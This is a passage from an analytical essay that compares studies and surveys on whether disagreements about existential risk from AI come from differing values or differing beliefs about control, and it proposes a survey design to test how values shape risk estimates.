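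Koçak and colleagues found that values rarely lie at the root of disagreements about existential risk, while Oldenburg and Papyshev found a deep conflict over values. Each result was likely given the method used. Oldenburg and Papyshev studied manifestos, which exist partly to proclaim values, and at least two of their four points of comparison concerned values or visions of a good society. Koçak and colleagues studied podcasts and started from conclusions that contradicted each other, which favors finding disputes about what will happen.

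One statement in Field's survey, about values, was that some present or future AIs may have a welfare people should care about. Overall, 57% agreed, and Field says that support was similar across professions and had little to do with other beliefs. But the averages differ by profession, at 4.29 for safety researchers, 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry. The difference may not mean much, because the survey included so few safety researchers.

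The results are easier to reconcile if values mostly affect what people want done about AI, and beliefs about control mostly affect how likely they think a catastrophe is. Andreessen's manifesto stresses the value of growth and MIRI's text stresses the value of survival, but Andreessen argues that there is no good reason to believe in a high risk of extinction, not that growth is worth that risk. If he came to believe in the risk, he might well accept some limits on AI, so part of their conflict over values may follow from a disagreement about facts.

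DAIR's disagreement with MIRI looks less likely to disappear in this way. Even if both gave the same probability of catastrophe, they could still disagree about whether experts and governments or the communities that AI affects should decide what to do. This is a real conflict over who should have power, but it would not by itself make one group's estimate a hundred times the other's.

Research on the public shows that values and forecasts can be hard to separate. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports why some Americans rejected a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many said that other problems should come first, which sounds like a value judgment, but many of the same people added that other threats were more imminent, which is a forecast. Only 8.8% said that AI would be under human control. People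 naturally gave answers about priorities because the question was about priorities. A question about the probability of extinction might have drawn more answers about control.

Values could also influence risk estimates in a way none of these studies would detect. Someone who dislikes regulation may find arguments for AI risk less convincing without giving that as a reason. Koçak and colleagues analyzed only the reasons speakers expressed, and say they make no claim about where the differences came from. To test for this influence, researchers could ask people about regulation and economic growth before mentioning AI, then ask for their estimates of the risk and the policies they prefer. If the first answers predicted the policies but not the estimates, people's values would be affecting what they want done about AI but not how dangerous they think it is.
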